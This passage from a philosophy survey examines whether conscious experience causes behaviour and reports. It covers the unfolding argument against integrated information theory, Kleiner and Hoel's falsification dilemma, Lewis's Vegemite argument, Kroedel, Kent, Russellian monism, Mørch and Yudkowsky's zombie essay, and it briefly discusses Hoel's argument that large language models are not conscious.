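       lamp                A1    →    A2    →    A3  →  lamp
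```

In the loop, unit B stores A's state from one second earlier. Each second, A takes on the state stored in B, or the opposite state if someone presses the button. In the chain, three separate units replace A, one for each second. A1 turns on if someone presses the button in the first second. A2 copies A1, or takes the opposite state if there is a press in the next second, and A3 does the same with A2 in the third.

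Suppose the presses come in the first and third seconds. In the loop, A comes on, stays on and then goes off. In the chain, A1 comes on, A2 comes on and A3 stays off. Both lamps stay dark. The two lamps match for all eight possible patterns of pressing.

As Doerig and colleagues describe the theory, the loop has phi above zero because it contains feedback, and the chain has zero phi. The theory therefore implies that the loop is very slightly conscious and the chain is not, although nobody could tell them apart by pressing buttons and watching lamps.

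The same reasoning applies to a whole brain, if we treat it as a network that turns inputs into outputs. A feedforward "brain" could behave exactly like a human one, describing the look of red in the same words and complaining of toothache at the same times. But it would be enormous, since even the chain needs an extra unit for every extra second. Doerig and colleagues suggest that real brains use feedback because they have to fit inside a skull and run on limited energy. If so, phi could be a good sign of consciousness in humans without being what consciousness consists in.

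Their argument runs as follows:

1. Scientists test theories of consciousness with physical measurements that rest on people's reports.
2. For any recurrent network, there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs.
3. No experiment can distinguish the two networks except by measuring what happens inside them.
4. Measurements of the inside cannot be used to decide in advance which network is conscious, because a theory is supposed to tell us how the inside relates to consciousness.
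5. So if the feedforward network can be conscious, the theory is false, and if its defenders insist that the network is not conscious, no experiment can test the theory.

The argument also applies to *what* a system experiences. Doerig and colleagues imagine a feedforward network that takes part in the rivalry experiment. An engineer inserts a recurrent part whose structure, according to the theory, amounts to the smell of ham, then adds a feedforward part that exactly undoes its effect on the signals. The system still reports a cat, but the theory implies that it smells ham. If the inserted part had the structure of seeing a cat, the report would be correct, but only by coincidence.

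Unfolded systems can exist under the actual laws of nature, whereas zombies could exist only if those laws were different. Anyone with a few electronic parts could build the chain, and researchers have trained both feedforward and recurrent networks to play Atari video games better than people do. The argument therefore challenges theories on which consciousness depends on how a system is wired, regardless of what the wiring achieves, but it does not threaten physicalism in general.

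### Does the theory make experience epiphenomenal?

Defenders of integrated information theory reject the restriction on looking inside a system. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020) summarises a published defence whose authors accuse their critics of assuming that only behaviour and function matter. They think it is fair to trust a human's report over a black box's, given what we know about the human's insides. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) explains why someone might think the insides matter. A feedforward network can match a recurrent one's results, but its components do not constrain each other in the same way. If consciousness depends on the physical pattern of causes, that difference is relevant to whether each network is conscious.

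It seems reasonable to trust humans more. I know that I am conscious, and other people's brains are like mine, whereas an unfolded brain would be very unlike mine. But this does not show which feature of human brains matters. Awake people have higher phi than people in a coma, but they also broadcast more information and do more of almost everything else.

Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, replied that the theory makes both the level and the content of consciousness epiphenomenal. If reports can fail so completely to match experience, we cannot trust them, even when they are about our own experience. Yet the theory's starting points, such as the claim that experience is unified, rest on such reports, so anyone who accepts the theory has reason to reject those starting points.

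The charge is only partly fair. Huxley held that experience has no effects at all. In the loop, though, A and B do cause the lamp to light, so if an experience consists in such a pattern of causes, it is part of what causes the report. The chain doesn't show that the loop does nothing, just as a battery-powered clock doesn't show that the spring in another clock does nothing. The smell of ham is a harder case, because the system's next part cancels everything the ham structure does, and the same words would come out without it. Defenders can say that human brains contain nothing so contrived, but they would still need to explain why the structure that is the smell of ham tends to make people say "ham".

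### Predictions and inferences

Kleiner and Hoel (2020), in *Falsification and consciousness*, argue that the problem affects nearly every scientific theory of consciousness. On their account, testing a theory means comparing two results. The theory uses data about the inside of a system, such as a brain scan, to predict what the system is experiencing. The experimenter uses other data, usually a report, to infer what it is experiencing. If *o* stands for all the data from one trial, *pred(o)* for the experiences the theory allows and *inf(o)* for the experience the experimenter infers, then the trial counts against the theory when

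inf(o) ∉ pred(o)

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones. Strictly, this shows only that either the theory or the inference is wrong.

Suppose that the inside can vary while the report stays the same. Then:

1. A person says "I see a cat", and the theory predicts from a scan that they see a cat.
2. Any informative theory makes an incompatible prediction for some other possible scan, for instance that the system sees nothing.
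3. Because the inside and the report can vary independently, some other system could produce that other scan and still report a cat.
4. The experimenter works from the report, and so infers that both systems see a cat.
5. The theory's two predictions cannot both agree with this inference, so at least one trial is a mismatch.

Kleiner and Hoel call swapping one system for another like this a *substitution*. Examples include unfolding and replacing a brain with a suitably programmed computer. Since they can find a substitution for any report, they conclude that either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is already false.

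An experiment that relies on reports cannot falsify a theory that equates consciousness with what a system can report. In some versions of global workspace theory, a person is conscious of exactly the information that is available for report. If the person says "cat", the experimenter infers that they see a cat. The theory predicts the same thing, because information about a cat was available for report. The inference and the prediction will therefore agree whatever the data. Kleiner and Hoel prove that this happens whenever the report data completely determine the data the theory uses.

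Global workspace theory faces different problems depending on how its supporters state it. Doerig and colleagues thought it was safe from their argument because a feedforward network can broadcast too. They sketch one in which each layer copies the stored information to the next, and other processes read it when needed. But Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, points out that a substitute system can lack a workspace. A *lookup table*, a list that pairs every possible input with an output, could give the same answers without broadcasting anything. If the theory implies that the table is not conscious, its prediction changes while the outputs stay the same, which is the mismatch that integrated information theory also faces.

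Ganesh (2020) argued in *No Substitute for Functionalism* that no substitutions exist for a broad class of theories that explain consciousness by function. Hoel answers this kind of defence by arguing that if a theory's predictions can change only when the outputs do, the theory merely restates the outputs. He thinks theories that explain only why people *claim* to be conscious are especially at risk, including Graziano's theory that awareness is the brain's model of its own attention. This should not worry an illusionist much, because Graziano's theory is testable as an explanation of what people say, and illusionists think there is nothing further to explain. Researchers could find, for example, that the brain contains no such model, or that damaging the model leaves people's claims unchanged.

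### Experience without a measuring instrument

Other sciences avoid this dilemma, and Kleiner and Hoel explain why by comparing consciousness with temperature. A physicist can use a theory to calculate a gas's temperature from the motion of its molecules. The physicist can also put a thermometer in the gas, and the temperature affects the reading. In studies of consciousness, both the scan and the report come from the physical system, and Kleiner and Hoel's diagram has no arrow from experience to the data.

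Epiphenomenalists also believe this, as does anyone who thinks that physical events fully explain reports. Some physicalists would add that the experience *is* one of those physical events and therefore does affect the report. Even if they are right, the experimenter has no instrument that measures the experience.

An epiphenomenalist's psychophysical laws serve as a theory of consciousness. Suppose one law is that a certain pattern of firing in the cortex always produces an ache. If a substitute that lacked this pattern still said "my tooth hurts", the report would count against the law. But if the law is that an ache accompanies whatever event leads to the words "my tooth hurts", no report could count against it.

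Epiphenomenalists can refuse to trust reports from unfolded brains. On Robinson's view, a report expresses knowledge only if the event that produces it normally comes with the experience, and nobody has shown this for them. Kleiner and Hoel consider a similar proposal, that scientists should test theories only on humans. They object that an animal's pained behaviour would then not count as evidence against a theory that implies the animal feels no pain. They also think the dilemma would probably return within human brains. For example, a researcher might use magnetic pulses to change the activity that a theory links to consciousness without changing what the person says.

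The result undermines the hope that epiphenomenalists could leave the discovery of psychophysical laws to neuroscience. Neuroscientists can find which brain events go with which reports, but to infer which experiences go with those events, they must assume that the reports are accurate, and according to epiphenomenalism the experiences do nothing to make them accurate. Epiphenomenalism could still be true, since nature could contain laws that no experiment can confirm.

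Kleiner and Hoel see two ways out. One is a theory whose predictions depend only partly on reports, though in 2020 they knew of no such theory. The other is to deny that the physical world is causally closed. If experiences changed what neurons did in ways physics would not lead us to expect, researchers could look for those changes. Interactionists can therefore hope to find evidence that epiphenomenalists say does not exist.

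### A framework in which the whole acts on its parts

The roboticists Yoshiyuki Ohmura and Yasuo Kuniyoshi want consciousness to have effects without adding a nonphysical force. In the original version of *Why Consciousness Should Explain Physical Phenomena* (2025), they traced epiphenomenalism to the assumption that laws about neurons are enough to explain what neurons do. They proposed that the brain also follows laws at the level of the whole, and that the two sets of laws interact.

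Their model treats a whole neural network as a function that turns one pattern into another. For example, one network might rotate a picture and another enlarge it. A separate circuit selects these two networks and sets the condition that rotating and then enlarging should give the same result as enlarging and then rotating. If the results differ, feedback adjusts the neurons and synapses in both networks until they agree. Later the circuit may select other networks or set another condition.

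Ohmura and Kuniyoshi regard the change of condition as a cause at the level of the whole, and the adjustment of the synapses as its effect on the parts. They think consciousness requires this kind of feedback and in turn affects the brain by influencing what the circuit selects next, much as attention does.

The revised version, *Avoiding Epiphenomenalism in Theories of Consciousness*, emphasizes more strongly the distinction between physics and causation. Newton's second law relates force, mass and acceleration, but the equation has no causal direction. A causal model adds one, because we can change an object's acceleration by changing the force on it but cannot easily do the reverse. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi (2026) argue in *Causal Stance* that Jaegwon Kim, whose work made causal closure central to this debate, effectively equated physical causation with deterministic physical law.

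This is a sensible answer to the view that only neurons, and never larger brain structures, have effects. It is less clear that it gives experience a causal role. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi accept that if we leave out the direction of causation, their model becomes an ordinary physical system in which each state determines the next. Circuits made of neurons select the networks and adjust the synapses, and one could describe all of this without mentioning experience. Chalmers made the same point about Eccles's psychons.

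The framework also doesn't rule out substitutions. Ohmura and Kuniyoshi hold that a system's internal mechanisms, not its inputs and outputs, determine whether it is conscious. A system without their feedback mechanism could therefore make the same reports as one that has it. They suggest building the model in simulations and robots, which could show whether it behaves as brains do. Researchers would still have to infer any experience from its behaviour alone.

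### Reports from machines

Other writers besides Elitzur have proposed treating a machine's puzzlement about consciousness as evidence that it is conscious. The philosopher Aaron Sloman suggested a Turing test for "robot philosophers" in 2007, and Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner proposed an "artificial consciousness test" in 2017. Muehlhauser and Shlegeris's tiny program prompted Chalmers to urge caution about such tests, and his caution applies even more to language models, because they learned to talk from human writing. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described an idea he attributes to his former colleague Ilya Sutskever, which is to train a model on text that never mentions consciousness and see what emerges. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) objects that removing explicit mentions would not be enough. Hoel's 2025 argument does not depend on what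 the models say about themselves. One can replace a language model with a network that has a single hidden layer, and replace that network with a lookup table, without changing any output. Hoel thinks no informative theory could count the table as conscious. A theory that counts the model as conscious would then either fail when someone substitutes the table or be impossible to test, and Hoel concludes that the models are not conscious. The argument may not apply to people, because they never stop learning and a fixed substitute would soon stop matching them. Hoel's *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (2026) proposes designing AI systems to be as much like lookup tables as possible, so that hardly any theory could count them as conscious. The 2025 conclusion assumes, as Hoel says, that some testable and informative theory of consciousness is true. Epiphenomenalists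 have a particular reason to doubt this, because they think experiences have no effects that a test could detect.

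## 2018 to 2025: Views on which experience causes the reports

Most people would say that a patient with toothache says "my tooth hurts" because it hurts. Physicalists, interactionists and Russellian monists can all accept this, and from about 2018 several philosophers and physicists worked out new versions of these views. But the ache could affect the brain without explaining the report. A full explanation would show what the feeling has to do with the patient saying that the tooth *hurts* rather than tickles. The American philosopher David Lewis had already argued in the 1980s that showing this is harder than it seems.

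### Lewis and the taste of Vegemite

Lewis (1983), in *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"*, replied to Jackson's story of Mary using the taste of Vegemite, a yeast spread, instead of colour. People who have never tasted Vegemite do not know what it is like, and no amount of chemistry or physiology would tell them. Believers in qualia infer that the first taste brings a special kind of information, which Lewis called phenomenal information.

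Lewis (1988), in *What Experience Teaches*, argued against this inference. Anyone who believes in phenomenal information, he thought, ends up with a form of epiphenomenalism, even if they insist that experiences change what happens in the brain. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that by tasting Vegemite you learn that it tastes like V1. For all that physics could have told you, it might have tasted like V2.
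2. Suppose also that the taste has some physical effect, such as making you pull a face.
3. Knowing about this effect leaves two possibilities open. Either V1 produces it under one law, or V2 produces it under a different law.
4. These two possibilities are alike in every physical respect.
5. So it makes no physical difference that Vegemite tastes like V1 and not like V2.

The same goes for toothache. In one possible world an ache makes the patient say "my tooth hurts", and in another, with different laws, a tickle has exactly the same effects. Corabi's imaginary animals, which are attracted to pain and repelled by delight, are another example.

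Lewis assumed that epiphenomenalism is false, so he concluded that there is no phenomenal information. He thought that knowing a taste consists of abilities, such as recognising it, imagining it, and predicting whether you would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. He compared us to a device that stores facts and also makes a template of each pattern it encounters. Even with a full description of a new pattern, the device would have no template until it encountered the pattern. It would then gain an ability without gaining any information.

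People who find this account of Mary unconvincing still have to deal with the Vegemite argument, though it is easy to overstate. Showing that something else could have replaced V1 does not show that V1 does nothing, just as a spring can drive a clock that could have run on a battery. An ache might cause someone to say "my tooth hurts" even though its painful feel does not explain why they said those words. The views in this section all treat experience as a cause, but on most of them its feel explains nothing.

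### Pain as a brain state

Physicalists who identify pain with a brain state can say that it causes the report, though they still face Chalmers's charge of explanatory irrelevance.

Kim raises a related worry. The same belief can probably occur in people whose brains are in different states, so the belief is not identical to any one of those states. But the brain state seems to be enough to produce the behaviour, so the belief seems to contribute nothing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober replied in 2007 with an example about mice. To find out whether the length of a mouse's tail affects the length of its offspring's tails, a scientist can cut the parents' tails and leave their genes unchanged. The offspring's tails turn out as long as ever, so their length depends on the parents' genes rather than the parents' tails. A similar test for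 pain would have to remove the pain and leave the brain state as it was. If pain *is* the brain state, this is impossible even in principle, and it makes no sense to ask what pain contributes beyond the brain state.

This is a good answer for someone who already accepts the identity, but it gives nobody else a reason to accept it, because a dualist thinks the pain could be missing while the brain state remained, as in a zombie. The same encyclopedia entry adds that we cannot see why any pattern of neural activity *has* to come with pain, so learning that one of the neural events is a pain would not help us understand the patient's words.

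The identity view accounts for the content of the report better than this suggests. If "hurts" refers to a certain brain state, and that state produced the word, then the report is true for an ordinary reason. But if the patient adds that the pain is horrible, a brain state produces that remark too, and it still needs explaining why a state that makes people say "horrible" should feel horrible. On Shoemaker's functionalism, the explanation is that being in pain partly consists in being in a state with such effects. Physicalists who think zombies are conceivable cannot give this explanation, because they accept that the effects are conceivable without the feeling.

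### Kroedel's headache

Dualists can also say that experience causes behaviour without supposing that it pushes any neurons around. Kroedel (2019), in *Mental Causation by Counterfactual Dependence*, starts from the principle that one event causes a later one if the later event would not have happened without it. Someone has a headache and reaches for an aspirin. Various brain states could produce a headache under the psychophysical laws, and Kroedel calls them its bases. He then argues:

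1. If none of the bases had occurred, there would have been no headache.
2. If there had been no headache, none of the bases would have occurred.
3. If none of the bases had occurred, the hand would not have moved.
4. So if there had been no headache, the hand would not have moved.

The principle implies that the headache caused the movement. The argument needs the first step because statements about what would have happened cannot always be chained without such a link.

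The second step is where a dualist runs into trouble. Its truth depends on which imaginary situation without a headache is most like what really happened, and Kroedel judges this by a ranking that Lewis proposed in 1979. On that ranking, it matters most to avoid large breaches of natural law, and next to keep as much of history as possible exactly the same. Avoiding one small, local breach matters less. There are two main candidates:

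- A small breach of physical law prevents the brain state. The headache does not occur, the hand stays still, and history goes differently from then on.
- A psychophysical law fails once. The brain state occurs without a headache, the hand moves, and the physical world carries on exactly as it did.

Both scenarios involve one small breach of natural law, but the second keeps far more of history the same, so it ranks higher on Lewis's measure of similarity. On that ranking, the hand would have moved without the headache, as epiphenomenalists say.

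Kroedel solves this by treating any breach of the psychophysical laws as a greater departure from reality than even a large breach of physics. The situation in which the brain state never occurs then counts as closer to reality, which makes the second step true. He calls this position super-nomological dualism. On this view, the psychophysical laws could not have failed as easily as the laws of physics. Kroedel still allows that they could have failed, because most dualists want zombies to be possible.

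Robinson's barometer shows the effect of this special status. To test whether the barometer's fall causes the storm, we keep the past fixed, including the drop in air pressure, and imagine only that the needle stuck. The storm still comes, so the fall fails the test. The headache passes because, on Kroedel's view, the psychophysical laws link it to a brain state that occurs at the same moment, and we must keep those laws fixed when we imagine the headache absent. We therefore have to imagine the brain state absent too, and then the hand doesn't move.

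But one could argue the same way about a barometer. Suppose its needle moves at the very instant the pressure drops, and we treat the law connecting them as harder to break than the laws of weather. The needle could then have stayed still only if the pressure had stayed up, so by Kroedel's principle its movement would help to cause the storm. Hardly anyone would accept that. Kroedel can reply that we have no reason to posit such a law for barometers, but then dualists need a good reason to posit one for headaches.

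He offers two reasons. First, it may be easier to imagine electricity without magnetism than one's body without one's mind, and the special status would explain why. This fits badly with the usual case for dualism, which depends on our ability to imagine the body without the mind. Second, dualists who are convinced that the mind affects behaviour may assume what they need to save that conviction, as astrophysicists posited dark matter to save their theory of gravity. But dark matter should have other effects that astronomers can look for, such as bending light, whereas nobody could observe a law's special status in this way.

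Epiphenomenalists may also say that Kroedel has only changed the meaning of "cause". They can agree that the movement depends on the headache in his sense and still hold that the brain alone produces it. Kroedel replies that ordinary physiology does not meet this stricter standard either. In a resting muscle, tense myosin proteins are ready to pull on neighbouring filaments, but tropomyosin molecules block the places where they would attach. A nerve signal triggers a release of calcium, which makes the tropomyosin move aside, and the muscle contracts. The nerve removes an obstacle but does not supply the energy for the movement, so if causes had to pass energy along, nerve signals would not cause anyone to move or speak.

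That is a strong reply to the demand that a cause must push its effect, but it does not help with the words the patient chooses. If psychophysical laws with the same special status had linked the brain state to a tickle, the tickle would have caused the words "my tooth hurts". Kroedel's own treatment of a different case suggests that such a cause may explain little. Someone holds an aluminium ladder against a power line and gets a fatal shock. The ladder is opaque as well as conductive. Hardly any conductor is transparent, and nobody makes ladders from those that are, so if the ladder had not been opaque, there would probably have been no shock. Kroedel accepts that the opacity was a cause, but one with little explanatory relevance, and a critic can say the same of the headache.

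### What physics would have to allow

Interactionists deny causal closure and want more than this kind of dependence. *In Defence of Interactionism* argues that dualists should prefer interactionism to epiphenomenalism, partly because epiphenomenalism conflicts with widespread, deeply held intuitions. The thesis opens by quoting Lewis, who called interactionist dualism "a worthy opponent, daring to face empirical refutation", though he expected advances in physical explanation to make it unbelievable.

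The German psychologist Wilhelm Wundt noted in 1912 that even a simple sensation goes with a very complicated combination of nerve processes. The causes of speech are complicated too. This makes interactionism harder to hold, because an interactionist has to suppose that complicated brain activity produces a simple ache, which then produces further complicated activity, when the first activity could have led to the second directly. A simple cause can have elaborate effects, as when pressing one key starts a long program, but the program was already in the computer and the key does not determine what it prints. Likewise, an ache that only sets off a pattern already stored in the brain would not explain why we say "hurts".

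Quantum mechanics may leave room for experience to affect physical events. The theory describes a system by a wave function, which can combine several possible states and changes smoothly according to a deterministic equation. When someone measures the system, they find only one of these states, and the Born rule gives the probability of each. Physicists disagree about what turns the combination into a single result, or whether anything does. Some think the wave function collapses, and Eugene Wigner linked this collapse to consciousness in 1961. Kent's *Quanta and Qualia* (2016) describes a more precise version of the idea by Chalmers and McQueen, which uses Tononi's integrated information as a measure of consciousness.

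Such a proposal requires that collapse really happens and that it depends on a system's consciousness. Experiments could help test this, because larger or more integrated systems would depart from the smooth equation's predictions. But collapse alone would not explain what people say. Suppose the patient's brain is in a combination of a state that leads to "my tooth hurts" and one that leads to "I'm fine". If consciousness brings about the collapse and the Born rule still fixes the odds, then the patient's experience explains why there is only one result, but which result occurs is a matter of chance. Chalmers's own objection to interactionism also applies. One could state the law of collapse in terms of integrated information without mentioning how anything feels, and the law would work equally well in a world of zombies.

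### Kent's weighted probabilities

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, goes further and suggests that experience changes the probabilities of physical events. He rejects epiphenomenalism because of James's puzzle and because we seem to describe our experiences accurately. He writes that if experiences had no effects, we might escape from a tiger while aware of nothing, or aware only of a quantity from particle physics, the fermion numbers of our kneecaps.

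Kent notes that any law connecting brains to experience must leave out nearly everything that happens in a brain. He estimates that a brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each firing on average about 100 times a second, or about 10¹³ signals a second in total. People doing a word-recognition task may process only about 100 bits a second. To illustrate such a law, he invents a deliberately unrealistic one in which space is divided into tiny cubes, and whenever the matter in neighbouring cubes forms one of certain patterns, a particular elementary experience occurs.

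As it stands, this law is epiphenomenalist. Kent gives experience a role by adding a second law:

P_true(D) = C × P_q(D) × A(D)

Here D is one possible distribution of all the experiences in the history of the universe. P_q(D) is the probability that ordinary quantum theory gives D, and A(D) is a weight that depends only on the experiences. C is a constant that makes the final probabilities add up to 1.

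Suppose there are only two possible histories, each with a quantum probability of 50 per cent. One contains slightly more experience and has a weight of 1.02, while the other has a weight of 1. The true probabilities are then about 50.5 and 49.5 per cent. If weights generally favour histories with more experience, creatures whose brains produce a lot of it gain a small advantage, which makes them somewhat more likely to evolve. The weights apply to the whole of history at once, so an event might seem to depend on experiences that come later.

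Kent presents this only as proof that such a law could consistently exist, and does not want its details taken seriously. It does show that, but it does not explain why experiences match what people say about them. If the weight depends on the amount of experience, then replacing every ache with a tickle would leave every probability the same, and patients would still complain that their teeth hurt. Kent sees the same problem for pain and pleasure. He asks whether equations for an interaction would not work equally well with the two relabelled, and does not see how to solve the problem. This weakens his case against epiphenomenalism, because he had counted the theory's failure to explain why useful activities feel pleasant as one of its devastating problems.

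Kent thinks his approach is still worth pursuing because it could lead to new data. Physicists have sent large molecules through interferometers, which show whether an object behaves as a combination of states. Kent would like to see tests with viruses, bacteria and eventually larger creatures. He thinks there is perhaps a 15 per cent chance that something specifically to do with consciousness causes departures from quantum theory, and perhaps a 3 per cent chance that experiments will detect them within fifty years.

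### Zombies and a billiards shot

Brownstein (2025), in *On the Causal Efficacy of Qualia*, argues that physics counts against epiphenomenalism. When people write down what their experience is like, information about experience seems to enter the physical world. Brownstein asks where that information came from, since neither the equations of quantum mechanics nor a description of the early universe refers to experience.

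Brownstein imagines an island whose people have all been zombies from birth and have never met anyone conscious. If epiphenomenalism is true, they could begin to talk about seeing colours and having a single point of view. He thinks this is extremely unlikely.

Brownstein uses the de Broglie–Bohm version of quantum mechanics to explain why zombies nevertheless seem possible. In this theory, particles always have definite positions, the wave function guides them, and the starting conditions determine everything that follows. If a billiards player pocketed every ball with one shot, we could calculate backwards from the end of the shot to the cue ball's position and speed at the start. These numbers would look ordinary, but almost any others would have given a different result. Brownstein thinks philosophers make a similar selection when they imagine a zombie copy of our world. They take a physical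 history that experience may have helped to shape, remove the experience, and keep starting conditions that happen to lead to the same talk. He predicts that if we altered those conditions at random, within the limits of the Born rule, and ran the world again, the zombies would not make the same statements.

Brownstein's prediction is probably right, but it shows much less than he wants. He supports it with the principle that deterministic laws conserve information, which applies to every arrangement of matter. If we reran the Earth's history from slightly different conditions, there would probably be no English or railway timetables either, but that wouldn't show that timetables guide particles. The important question is whether creatures who can talk would *usually* come to talk about experience. Chalmers's machine that "just sees" a red tricycle suggests that many of them might, since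 it needs no experience to talk that way. If so, talk of experience on the zombie island needs no special starting conditions. Brownstein's doubt about the islanders is close to Elitzur's claim that only a being with qualia would be baffled by qualia.

Brownstein himself thinks that experience influences which of the wave function's many branches the particles follow. For this to be true, the Born rule would have to be slightly wrong, which experiments could reveal. But Brownstein says only that experience guides people down a branch compatible with what they feel. He gives no law by which an ache selects the branch where the person says "hurts", so the match between the words and the feeling remains unexplained.

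### Experience as the inner nature of matter

Russellian monists hope to explain how experience can be a cause without changing any prediction of physics. They hold that experience, or something that makes it up, is the inner nature of physical properties such as charge.

The philosopher Denis Robinson pointed out in 1993 that Lewis's argument also seems to apply to quarks. Suppose that a quark has inner nature I1 and behaves as physics describes. A quark with inner nature I2 would behave the same way under suitably different laws, so it makes no physical difference which nature quarks have. If Lewis's argument shows that tastes are epiphenomenal, this one shows that the inner natures of all basic particles are too. Some people may conclude from this that particles have no inner nature. It could also mean that Lewis's argument proves too much, since something replaceable can still have effects.

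Chalmers had argued that causal powers without an inner nature would be "empty placeholders", and that experience therefore helps supply what they need. In *Can the Russellian monist escape the epiphenomenalist's paradox?*, Chan agrees that this distinguishes Russellian monism from epiphenomenalism but denies that the view escapes the paradox of phenomenal judgment. We can imagine a world whose particles have all the same powers as ours but an inner nature with nothing experiential about it. Chan calls such inner natures *zombie bases*.

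Chan separates two questions. One is whether experience contributes to a brain that can produce information about experience. Russellian monists can say that it does, but it contributes to a chair in the same way. The other is whether the brain *tracks* experience, so that the reports it produces depend on what the experience is. On Robert Nozick's well-known account, a belief tracks a fact if the person would hold the belief if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. Chan objects that people with zombie bases would hold all the same beliefs about their experience as we do.

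Russellian monists may do better on Nozick's test than Chan allows, because the test concerns what would happen if the fact were otherwise and things were as much like reality as possible. If the patient were not in pain, the tooth would most likely be healthy, and the patient would not complain. A world in which every particle has a different inner nature is much less like ours. So the report may track the pain well enough to count as knowledge, as Robinson's common-cause reply also says. But Chan's example shows that the *character* of the inner nature does not help to explain the patient's words. Howell (2014) reaches a similar conclusion in *The Russellian Monist's Problems with Mental Causation*. He thinks a Russellian monist can hope at most that experiences are causally relevant, though not because of how they feel. Alter and Coleman, in *Russellian Monism and Mental Causation*, reject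 the argument that Russellian monism is no better off than epiphenomenalism.

William Robinson raised a separate doubt in 2018, which he summarises in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An electron always has its charge, so if the inner nature of charge is some quality of experience, that quality is always present in our brains. But we experience no quality all the time, and a toothache comes and goes. So no particle's quality can by itself be the ache, which must come from the way a great many particles are arranged. According to the theory, though, the particles' own qualities underlie their effects on each other, and the ache seems to be a further result with no effects of its own. Robinson concludes that the theory may give our sensations no more of a causal role than epiphenomenalism does.

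A Russellian monist can answer that the ache consists entirely of the particles' qualities and has its effects through them, just as a wall consists entirely of bricks and stops the wind because they do. But nobody knows how to work out an ache from the qualities of electrons and quarks in the way that we can work out a wall from the arrangement of its bricks.

### Pain that makes its subject try to avoid it

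Of these views, only the one Mørch defends in *Phenomenal Powers* directly denies that experiences could have each other's effects. As in her answer to James, she holds that the feeling of pain itself makes people try to avoid it unless something interferes. The word "pain" refers to that feeling, not to whatever makes people try to avoid something, and the effect follows from the nature of the feeling.

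Mørch is responding to Hume, who claimed that we can always imagine a cause without its usual effect. This seems true of physical causes, since we can imagine one billiard ball hitting another without moving it. But Mørch thinks that if pain makes people do anything at all, we cannot imagine it making them pursue pain for its own sake. She adds that anyone who felt pain for the first time could predict its effect without having seen any examples, and that the feeling explains the effect without a law.

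People sometimes seek pain, but Mørch thinks they always have some other motive. Someone cleans a wound to avoid a worse infection, and masochists seem to want the excitement or pleasure that comes with certain pains in certain settings. Pain asymbolia is a harder case. People with this rare condition say they feel pain but do not seem to mind it. One possible answer is that they have lost the unpleasant part of the feeling, and that this part has the power.

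If Mørch is right, Lewis's swap is impossible for pain and pleasure because no law could give delight the effects of agony. The feel of pain would then help explain its effects. It is less clear that this explains reports. In her view, pain makes people *try* to avoid it, but trying is a mental event, and she finds it fully conceivable that it never causes a muscle to move. To explain how trying causes movement, she would most likely add a form of Russellian monism on which physical things are relations between experiences. Her view would then also face that theory's problem of how particles' experiences combine into ours.

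In *The Phenomenal Powers View and the Meta-Problem of Consciousness*, Mørch considers how experiences might produce beliefs about themselves. She draws on Harold Langsam, who thinks the effect of an experience depends on where a person directs their attention. Someone who sees a tomato and attends to the world will come to believe that something red is in front of them, while someone who attends to the experience will come to believe that they are having an experience with that quality. On this account, the quality explains the content of the belief, which the other views fail to explain.

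Mørch acknowledges that the case is weaker here than it is for pain. She does not find it clearly conceivable that someone could attend to an experience without forming such a belief, but she does not find it as clearly inconceivable as pain that attracts. One reason is that nobody has a clear account of inward attention. Philosophers also disagree about whether beliefs feel like anything, and beliefs may have to feel like something for an experience to produce them in this way.

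Even if experiences produce these beliefs, something without experience might produce them too. Mørch thinks this can be ruled out only if all causal powers belong to experiences, which makes experience present throughout nature. Other Russellian monists may already believe that, but she thinks they still need her account of powers. Without it, the laws of nature might have allowed the wrong experiences to produce our beliefs about consciousness. For example, the experience of accepting an argument for illusionism might have produced the belief that one is conscious.

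## 2008 to 2026: Is the match between experience and report a coincidence?

Even if an ache makes the patient say "my tooth hurts", it is hard to see why the laws of nature pair the ache with that sentence rather than a false one. If epiphenomenalism is true, it is hard to see why any ache accompanies the sentence at all. Several philosophers conclude that, on these views, we are extraordinarily lucky that what we say about our experiences is true.

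Jerome Shaffer had already made this complaint in *Philosophy of Mind* (1964), against parallelism, Leibniz's view that mind and body correspond without affecting each other. Noa Latham later made it against Chalmers's dualism, in an article that Chalmers dates to 1998 and other writers to 2000. Latham started from the dualist's own claim that the brain processes behind our judgments could occur without consciousness. Gómez-Torrente (2023), in *Consciousness, psychophysical harmony, and anthropic reasoning*, counts Latham among the philosophers who regard the luck as a serious problem for dualism and offer dualists no solution.

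### The speaker and the listener

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008) contains the best-known version of the argument. Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, first asks why zombies seem easy to imagine. Someone opens the fridge, finds no orange juice and thinks "Darn, I'm out of orange juice." Many people picture consciousness as a listener who hears such silent sentences but never speaks. If the listener went away, the sentences would presumably continue with nobody to hear them, and the person would be a zombie.

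This picture runs into trouble when the sentences are about the listener. If you attend to your own awareness, you will think "I am aware that I am aware", and you can say it aloud. The part of you that talks seems to have detected the listener. Yudkowsky compares people who call consciousness inert to someone who receives a black box from aliens and concludes that it does nothing, because it never answers questions or turns lead into gold. But the owner can see the box and feel its weight. If the aliens had left a second box that really did nothing, it could be in the living room and nobody would ever know.

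Yudkowsky then turns to Chalmers's claim that having an experience justifies believing in it. Even if there is an inner Chalmers who has experiences and justified beliefs about them, physical fingers typed *The Conscious Mind*. If the physical world is causally closed, the inner Chalmers played no part in moving them. Yudkowsky calls the physical system that typed the book the outer Chalmers, and it types the same book in the zombies' universe. He considers it deranged, because it writes at length about an inner core that has never affected it. Yet on Chalmers's theory everything it writes about that core is true, by what Yudkowsky calls "a separate and additional miracle". The miracle cannot be logically necessary, because then zombies would be impossible. It happens to occur in our universe, and no experiment could confirm that it does.

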